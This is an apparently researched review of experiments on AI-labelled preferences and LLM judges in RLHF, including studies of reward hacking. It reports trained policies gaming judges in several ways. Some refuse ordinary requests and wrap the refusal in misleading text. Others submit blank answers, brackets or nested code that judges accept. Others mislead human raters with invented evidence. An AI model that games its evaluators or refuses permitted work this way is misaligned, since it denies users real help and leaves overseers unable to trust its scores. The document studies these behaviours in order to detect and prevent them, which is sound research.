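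The next reward model is trained on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that the previous reward model supported most strongly. Most of the doubtful pairs in between are left out. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset, and the policy is trained on those labels with DPO.

The comparison included GPT-4o's labels alone, the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, and human labels throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting policies with the SFT model:

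| Source of labels | Win rate, chat | Win rate, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted method used human labels for 6% of the chat pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. Without any human labels, repeating the rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on chat only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method raised it to 87.7%. When the researchers used human labels but neither repeated them for extra weight nor dropped the doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

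On chat, human labels produced a gain over SFT, but GPT-4o's labels alone did not. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which also used Anthropic's dialogue data, AI and human labels nearly tied. The models, algorithm and graders all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear. Together with GPT-4's poor result against OPT-125M, the chat result suggests that prompting a capable general model doesn't always yield labels as useful as human ones.

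The targeted labels also beat human labels throughout, even though people supplied far fewer of them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the final reward model, which cleans the data by replacing inconsistent individual labels with more uniform ones. Developers could clean an all-human dataset in much the same way, so the result doesn't show that AI labels improved on human judgement.

The saving may be smaller with ordinary human labels. After relabelling, Xu and colleagues' reward models matched 91.8% of human preferences on chat and 89.6% on summaries. Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained entirely on human labels, reached 72% to 79% on closely related data. Xu and colleagues' rates were probably higher because their test labels were cleaner or their pairs were easier to tell apart.

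The search for suspicious labels could also miss a steady bias. If GPT-4o preferred the cheerful closing message every time, the reward model would learn that preference and assign high confidence to the biased labels, making them look like the most reliable in the dataset. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but the sample is fewer than ten in every 10,000 pairs. That may expose a serious misunderstanding of the task, but probably not a bias that affects one verdict in ten. The statistical correction by Xia and colleagues doesn't rely on labels looking suspicious, but their sentiment experiment simulated AI errors by flipping 40% of labels at random, and random errors are easier to correct than a steady bias.

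#### Human labels as examples for the judge

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use human labels to guide AI judges on a much larger scale. People label a small "gold" set. They can use search engines and language models but must make the final decision themselves. When a reward model gets one of these pairs wrong, the method looks for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. A group of LLM judges labels those, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continues without people and selects 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million.

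The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed all the earlier open reward models the researchers tested on seven benchmarks. When they tested the parts of their method separately, they found that human annotation and human-guided AI labels both mattered. However, the benchmarks score only the reward models, and Liu and colleagues warn that higher scores on one popular benchmark often don't bring improvements elsewhere.

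Human labels may also be worth collecting for pairs that are close in quality. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a dataset for models that process images as well as text, relies on human annotators partly because its developers expect them to handle ambiguous questions and subtle differences better than a model would. That expectation does not come from a matched experiment. People also disagree most on close pairs, so their labels are worth the extra cost there only if they notice something the judge misses, such as a detail in an image. If neither people nor the judge can tell which response is better, the developer does better to drop the pair.

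### When an AI grades the result

Of the experiments here that trained policies on AI labels, only those by Lee and colleagues used human graders for the main comparisons. The others used GPT-4, Claude or a reward model. A model used as a grader can share the biases of the model that produced the labels, even if the two come from different companies, and can then favour the policy that learned those biases.

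*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small check of how much the choice of grader matters. Four LLM judges and a group of non-expert people compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the model it had started from:

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
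| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

People and LLM judges both favoured the trained policy, but its win rate was 12.6 percentage points higher with the LLM judges, mostly because people declared more ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 83% of comparisons according to the LLM judges and 85% according to people. The LLM judges therefore overstated the number of improvements here.

Ties can distort the comparison more when two trained policies are about equally good. Suppose people prefer the policy trained on AI labels in 30% of comparisons, prefer the one trained on human labels in 30%, and call 40% ties. If an AI grader has the same preferences as the AI judge that labelled the training data, and so breaks half of the ties in favour of the first policy, it will report a 50% to 30% win for that policy. This gap would look like clear evidence that AI labels are better, although people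 have no overall preference between the two policies.

Human evaluators remove this problem, but the right evaluators depend on the question. Crowdworkers can say which summary they prefer, but a policy that gives medical advice needs assessment by doctors. On a contested political question, the result will depend on the evaluators' own views, and one group could produce a tie where another would have a clear preference.

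All of these experiments trained models to write summaries or chat answers, so a near-tie between AI and human labels in them is weak evidence about agents. To compare the two kinds of label fairly for the travel agent, researchers would also need to check the bookings themselves, and ask people only about what the bookings can't show, such as which of two suitable hotels they would rather stay in.

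## Training experiments: policies that learn to exploit the judge

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality that is independent of the judge. For the travel agent, this could be a program that looks up the actual bookings. Researchers can't check essays or medical advice this way, so they usually rely on a stronger model or a panel of models, which a policy can also learn to exploit.

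### Small judges and a gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold standard. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others first reasoned about the answer, having been trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning. The judges then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts, but these scores were not used as reward.

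Policies trained with non-reasoning judges clearly over-optimised for the judges' scores. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their gold-standard scores had dropped by the end of training. Larger judges delayed the drop and let the policies reach a higher peak first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold standard's scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' agreement with the gold standard before the policies' training would not have predicted this difference. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, multiplied by 100:

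| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' final scores from the gold standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, but not copied from the gold standard | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | high |

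Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to get high scores by refusing ordinary requests. It consistently surrounded the refusal with text that misled the judge into treating it as correct. The same tactic misled the gold-standard judge, even after several attempts to add warnings to its instructions. One possible reason is that the small judges had copied the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Policies trained with judges that had not copied this reasoning misled only their training judge.

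The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and preferred the policy's 89.6% of the time. The policy, which has 8 billion parameters, therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

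The training judge, the gold standard and this benchmark all indicated success, but a developer who read a handful of answers would have seen the problem.

### Exploiting rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement into narrow questions, but the judge can still get any of them wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts, but its own verdicts did not affect the reward.

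Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated how much of the judge's credit for newly credited criteria was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. For the weak judge on medical questions, the pattern was the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

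A test before training gave little warning of this. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria, measured against the panel's majority. By the end of training, most of the weak judge's new credit was false, though this is a share of newly credited criteria rather than of all criteria. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

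Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. For the Lisbon trip, a judge making the first error might pass the criterion "the hotel is central and has free cancellation" because the report mentions a central location. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

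Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model, but judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers covered more of the points in the rubric but were less accurate, concise and relevant. These are again verdicts by AI judges, but a bias towards length can't explain why the judges without the rubric preferred the starting model, because the trained policy's answers were longer.

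#### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers can't tell which of a judge's many biases a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each output against a rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the output had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, testing one feature at a time.

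The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, but the time it took varied widely:

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-praise | instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Layout | instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing | medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

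The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, so training towards good answers also makes the feature more common, and the policy finds the bonus sooner. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training probably suppressed it at first. The order isn't perfect, and there were only six runs. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

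Policies that learned to exploit a planted bias scored lower than policies trained without one. On an instruction-following benchmark, the policy's score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after training without a planted bias, but fell to between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with one. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, and the policies that exploited one scored between 36.1 and 44.4. In four of the six cases with a planted bias, the policy scored lower than the starting model.

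### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can't learn to exploit a flaw in the judge until it produces an output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct answer, but sometimes accepted worthless responses such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be right. For each kind of worthless response, they defined its *exposure* as

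$$E=N\,\hat p\,f$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs sampled per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that are of this kind, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for them. The result is the number of times the flaw earns a reward per step.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 outputs per step. If 2% of them trigger one flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, it accepts an average of 3.1 such outputs per step. If 0.3% trigger another flaw and the judge accepts 90% of those, the average is only 0.7. The policy should therefore find the first flaw sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the outputs that trigger the second.

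The researchers tested this on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. It almost never produced such responses on its own (19 times in 174,760 samples), so they planted 14 kinds of worthless response by fine-tuning it on examples. They varied how often each kind appeared, so that a flaw could be common in one run and rare in another. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted responses. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. Choosing the flaw with the highest false-positive rate would have correctly predicted the first one exploited in 6 of those runs, and choosing the one the policy triggered most often would have done so in 2.

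Exposure also worked well for predictions made in advance. It predicted the right flaw in all six further runs with only two planted flaws each, and in three of four runs where the researchers blocked one flaw with a rule.

#### When the more accurate judge is easier to exploit

One judge was made by fine-tuning another to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. But it accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

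Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had earlier seen the same contrast between these two judges. At each checkpoint they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the fine-tuned judge's reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts at around step 450. Training a judge to accept correct answers in unusual formats may also make it more likely to accept responses with no answer.

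#### Why hard prompts invite exploitation

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited judges only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time. On easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time, exploitation never took hold. The way GRPO compares outputs within a group helps explain this. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and the judge gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts only one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354 (dividing by seven rather than eight, as Lyu and colleagues do). If it accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463. The advantages are:

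| Accepted attempts | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | (1 − 0.125)/0.354 = 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 6 of 8 | (1 − 0.75)/0.463 = 0.54 | −1.62 |

A worthless response that the judge accepts therefore gains more than four times as much when it is the only accepted attempt. A rejected one also loses much less, because most of the other attempts failed too. A flaw spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. A flaw that the judge accepts 40% of the time tends to spread on problems where the judge accepts a fifth of all attempts, and to disappear where it accepts two thirds. This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked flaw. The judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for all the policy's outputs, and the flaw never spread.

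Requests that the travel agent can hardly ever satisfy, such as a trip to Lisbon for 600 euros during a festival, would be the dangerous ones. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth falsely claims success, a judge that accepts the claim gives the eighth attempt the whole reward.

The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. More importantly, all the exploited flaws were planted, and without planted responses the same policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The experiments also used one small policy, short mathematical answers and 14 known flaws. They show which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first, but give little evidence of how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

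Policies also learn to exploit judges when no one has planted a flaw. Gupta and Joshi report that in the run where Zhao and colleagues discovered that their judge gave high scores to empty responses, 94% of the policy's outputs had become the same opening phrase with no solution after it. They also report that in *AdvJudge-Zero*, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit blank answers.

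#### Errors that repeat across prompts

A flaw that works on every prompt is more dangerous than many flaws that each work on only one. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) demonstrated this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, which fixed the number of accepted errors. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

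Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the judge accepted a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer for all of them, the share averaged 16% after training, although results varied widely and the median run finished at 11%. With a higher learning rate, the share rose sharply in all ten runs. The problems share the same model parameters, so when the judge rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on the others. This correction is absent when the judge accepts the same wrong answer on every problem.

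This affects which of a judge's errors a developer should correct first. In the same experiment, two corrections that removed equally many accepted errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. It is better to start with the judge errors that let through mistakes the policy already makes on many prompts. For example, fixing a travel judge that accepts any confident final report should take priority over fixing one that has a single hotel's address wrong. This evidence comes from a toy model, though, with a rule rather than an LLM judge as the check.

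### Remedies tested in training

Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced false credit by using a stronger judge, but Liu and colleagues found that a larger judge only delayed exploitation. Developers can also change how the policy trains, update the judge, or stop training in time.

#### Limiting how the policy changes

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different one. They maximise

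$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average reward and $\nabla_\theta J$ is its gradient, which is large when a small change in the policy's parameters would change the reward a lot. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a judge's errors are often narrow. A particular string of brackets may fool it while a slightly different string fails, whereas a good answer stays good when the policy rephrases it. Penalising steep gradients should steer the policy away from such narrow peaks without holding it near its starting point.

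The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could see the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems:

| Source of reward and safeguard | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
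| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a safeguard, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems and produced stray brackets and formatting tags that raised its score. Gradient regularisation prevented this and did better than the KL penalty, but a rule that checked the answer did better still. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run. Gradient regularisation added little computation, because generating the answers took far longer than updating the policy.

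Gradient regularisation also did best in a chat experiment. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training preferences and graded the results, so part of the gain could come from the policy exploiting that model's biases more effectively.

The KL penalty helped in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, but Liu and colleagues found that it didn't stop exploitation. A penalty can help only if it's strong enough to keep the policy from reaching the exploit, and the two experiments used different judges, tasks and training lengths. *Reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, clearly beat a fixed reference in three of four summarising experiments but did slightly worse in two of the three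 chat experiments.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method, gradient regularisation, may fail where the judge is wrong over a broad range of outputs. If a judge gives high scores to every cheerful closing message, whatever its wording, rephrasing the message hardly changes the reward, so the method would not discourage the policy from adding one.

#### Updating the judge and watching for trouble

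Developers can retrain the judge on outputs that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero*, retraining on known exploits prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances in two sets of problems. The average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42. But a new search found other exploits that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so developers would probably have to repeat the retraining as the policy changes.

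Occasionally replacing the judge with a trusted check has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy's progress still slowed when a trusted check replaced the judge on every tenth step. Where the judge's flaw would otherwise have caused a complete collapse, the policy needed the check on every other step to prevent this, and it still kept producing the outputs that triggered the flaw.

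A developer can also stop training before the damage grows, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. With the weak judges, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's score kept rising until near the end. The method needs no other judge, but it can't detect faults in the rubric.

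Wang and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent could detect exploitation from training records. They gave it the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics from their six exploited runs, without telling it about the planted biases. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, which is probably easier to recognise than several natural ones at once.

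### Answers that fool people

Training on human feedback can also produce outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models with about 7 billion parameters, now several generations old. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs.

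For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming they had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

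| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | People's error rate | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers had hardly changed. The policies had learned to support wrong choices with selective or invented evidence, and to write incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests. Nobody had rewarded the policies for misleading people, but the behaviour they learned in order to earn reward also convinced people.

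The exploits in the newer experiments with AI judges look different. Blank answers and unnecessary refusals can score well with a judge but would fool few people. Human raters are more vulnerable to answers that take time to check, such as an argument that cites a passage the text doesn't contain. AI judges can also give credit for something that isn't there, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did with claims that the answers never made. None of these experiments trained matching policies, one against human raters and one against an AI judge, to see which one a policy learns to exploit sooner.

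Wen and colleagues' evaluators also worked under time pressure. The correct answer to each reading question came from three to five other people who had no time limit. A developer who wants human labels that a policy can't easily exploit may therefore have to pay for much more time per label. For the Lisbon trip, the labeler would need time to open the booking and find the hotel on a map instead of reading the agent's report.

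## Training experiments: agents rewarded by an AI judge

Researchers who train agents on an AI judge's verdicts can often check whether an agent completed its task, such as putting a meeting in the calendar, by using a program that reads the device's state or by having people look. Most of the experiments on chat answers had to rely on another AI judge to check the results.

### Imitating the steps a judge approves

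Pan, Zhang and colleagues improved two phone agents with *filtered behaviour cloning* (*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, 2024). An agent attempts many tasks, an AI judge picks out the useful steps, and the developer trains the agent to imitate them. The method needs no preference pairs because the judge only filters the training examples.

The judge had two parts. A vision model described each screenshot in words, and a language model used the descriptions, the user's request and the agent's actions to decide whether each step completed the task, made progress or didn't help. The researchers hid the request from the vision model because otherwise it more often described things that suited the request but weren't on the screen.

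| Training | iPhone tasks completed (of 52) | Android tasks completed (of 96) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 15 |
| Imitating all of the agent's own attempts | 11 | 18.9 |
| Imitating only the steps the judge approved | 14 | 26.0 |

The Android results after training are averages of three runs. The middle row shows that part of the improvement did not require a judge. The judge's filter accounts for 7.1 of the 11 additional tasks on Android and 3 of 6 on the iPhone. With only 52 iPhone test tasks, those 3 could easily be due to chance.

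People agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 sampled iPhone steps. The models are now several generations old, but the Android result is early evidence that an imperfect judge can improve a weak agent. Pan and colleagues also found errors in the usual alternative, human demonstrations. About 36% of those they checked from a widely used Android dataset had failed, often because the person had stopped early or done the wrong task.

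The paper's other well-known result involved no training. When a judge model judged that a GPT-4 web agent's attempt had failed, the agent reflected and tried again. This raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms. Rejecting a success did more harm than accepting a failure, because an agent that retried a finished task nearly always failed the second time. A judge that works well for retries may therefore be too lenient for training.

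### Reinforcement learning with a judge

*DigiRL* (2024) trained an Android agent on new attempts it made on up to 64 emulated phones at once, with a vision-language model judging the attempts. The trained agent completed 67.2% of tasks, compared with 38.5% for CogAgent, the best earlier agent. CogAgent was a different model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Filtered behaviour cloning is a closer comparison, and *DigiRL* improved on it by more than 9%.

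The judge's average error rate against human judgement was 2.8%. If the rate stayed low after the agent had trained on the judge's verdicts, these errors couldn't explain a gap of 28.7 percentage points.

*Digi-Q* (2025), from the same project, reduces the number of new attempts an agent needs. It trains a model on recorded attempts to predict how much each possible action will contribute to success, then uses those predictions to improve the agent. It outperformed the best earlier method by 21.2% on Android tasks. The improvement came from a better way of learning from rewards, so the result doesn't show whether a better judge would have helped.

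Wang and colleagues, who built the phone benchmark MobileJudgeBench, cite *WebRL* (2025) as evidence that reward model quality is critical when training web agents. They also mention two 2025 successors for phones, *MobileRL* and *MobileGUI-RL*, which use various reward sources.

### Do better judges train better agents?

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared agents that differed only in the source of their reward. They used GRPO to train UI-TARS-7B-SFT, an open model that operates phones, on AndroidWorld's easy tasks. At each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of two tasks and received a reward of 1 for each accepted attempt and 0 for each rejected one. Training ran for up to 300 steps.

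The reward came from one of four sources. One was AndroidWorld's own checking program, which inspects the device. The other three were the benchmark's simple judge, which views up to 48 screenshots, running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Afterwards, the checking program measured how often each agent succeeded:

| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, step 300 |
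| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents with more accurate reward sources succeeded more often, but the evidence that better judges train better agents is weaker than it appears from the table. The checking program both rewarded and tested the agent in the first row, so that agent could also benefit from learning the program's quirks. Wang and colleagues therefore treat its result as an upper bound. Two of the remaining three judges were equally accurate, so the main evidence is that the agent trained with GPT-5-mini as judge outperformed the other two.

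That lead is 4.3 points on the full task set at step 300, or 15 of the 348 test attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points. The three random seeds varied only the testing, and the reported computing time implies a single training run per reward source. A second run with the same judge might have ended a few points higher or lower. The best-checkpoint figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the same test.

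#### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen was a chance to see which kind of error does more damage. The published percentages imply the following counts on 205 human-labelled AndroidWorld attempts:

| Judge | Successes accepted (of 78) | Failures accepted (of 127) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 4 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73 | 18 | 80.2% |

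Suppose one of the agent's eight attempts at a task succeeds. If these error rates hold and the errors are independent, Qwen would accept at least one of the seven failures 66% of the time, and GPT-5.2 would do so 20% of the time. But GPT-5.2 would reject the one success 24% of the time, and Qwen 6% of the time. If a judge rejected all eight attempts, all the rewards would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from that task.

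The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as judge scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained with Qwen, comparing their best checkpoints, but the two tied on the full set at step 300. Wang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. GPT-5.2 failed to reward some successes, which may have hurt its agent nearly as much as Qwen's false rewards hurt the other, but one run per judge is too few to confirm this.

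GPT-5.2 was also a less accurate judge here than GPT-5-mini, although it is newer, so developers can't pick the best judge by release date.

### A rising reward without any success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task with a metal nut. The only reward came from a vision-language model acting as judge. Over five runs, this reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The judge tended to mark the task as complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

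The robot learned to control its movements from camera images, so it wasn't a language-model agent. But Qwen made the same kind of mistake when it accepted half-finished tasks on phones.

To fix the judge, Gumbsch and colleagues used a method they call Demo2Reward. They took three demonstrations of a task and cut them into clips that ended at different moments, so that they knew for each clip whether the task was complete. A second model then repeatedly rewrote the judge's instruction, and the method kept a new version if it improved this score:

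$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

The score gives a hundred times as much weight to rejecting unfinished attempts as to accepting finished ones. On a can-moving task, the judge with the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of $0.739+0.010=0.749$. With the new instruction, it rejected every unfinished clip but accepted only 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of $1+0.007=1.007$. The judge's accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of clip, fell from 87.0% to 84.4%, but the policy trained with the new instruction succeeded much more often.

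This is better evidence for strict judges than the phone experiment, because the same model judged under both instructions and the researchers repeated each training run five times. But they measured the rates on the same demonstrations they used to choose the instruction, so the judge may have made more mistakes on new attempts.

On four other simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%. The method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success check.

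Some instructions were odd, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge perceived it as red. An instruction tuned to one judge's mistakes may therefore mislead another judge.

### Overwhelming a judge that has the answer

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that got worthless answers past a reference-based judge. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that simulates a phone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of required actions written by people. A program checks that details such as the tool and the email's ID match exactly, and an LLM judge compares free text such as the wording of a message.

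This combination was far more accurate on 450 hand-labelled attempts than an LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria and gave the verdict alone:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge alone | 53% | 83% |
| Program with an LLM judge for free text | 99% | 95% |

An early version of the combined verifier nevertheless failed as a reward. In Gaia2's search tasks, the agent only has to find information and send it to the user. The verifier checks only one action, the message, so the exact comparisons can catch very little and the result depends almost entirely on how the LLM judge evaluates the text.

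During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling its messages with increasingly complex code. In one task, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It said it had found the person, but it sent a long series of nested conditional statements instead of a name, and the judge accepted the answer.

Froger and colleagues added a second check in which the judge assesses the message's style, whatever the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. They don't report how often the exploit had worked or how many follow-up runs they did, so the fix may only have held for the length of those runs. The 99% precision gives little assurance about a new exploit, because the agents that produced the labelled attempts hadn't trained against the verifier.

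### Improving an agent's instructions instead of its weights

Some developers use an AI judge to improve an agent without training the model. One model rewrites the agent's instructions, the judge scores the results, and the developer keeps the version with the best score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems for contract and code review. It is one engineer's account of private systems, with small test sets and single runs, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

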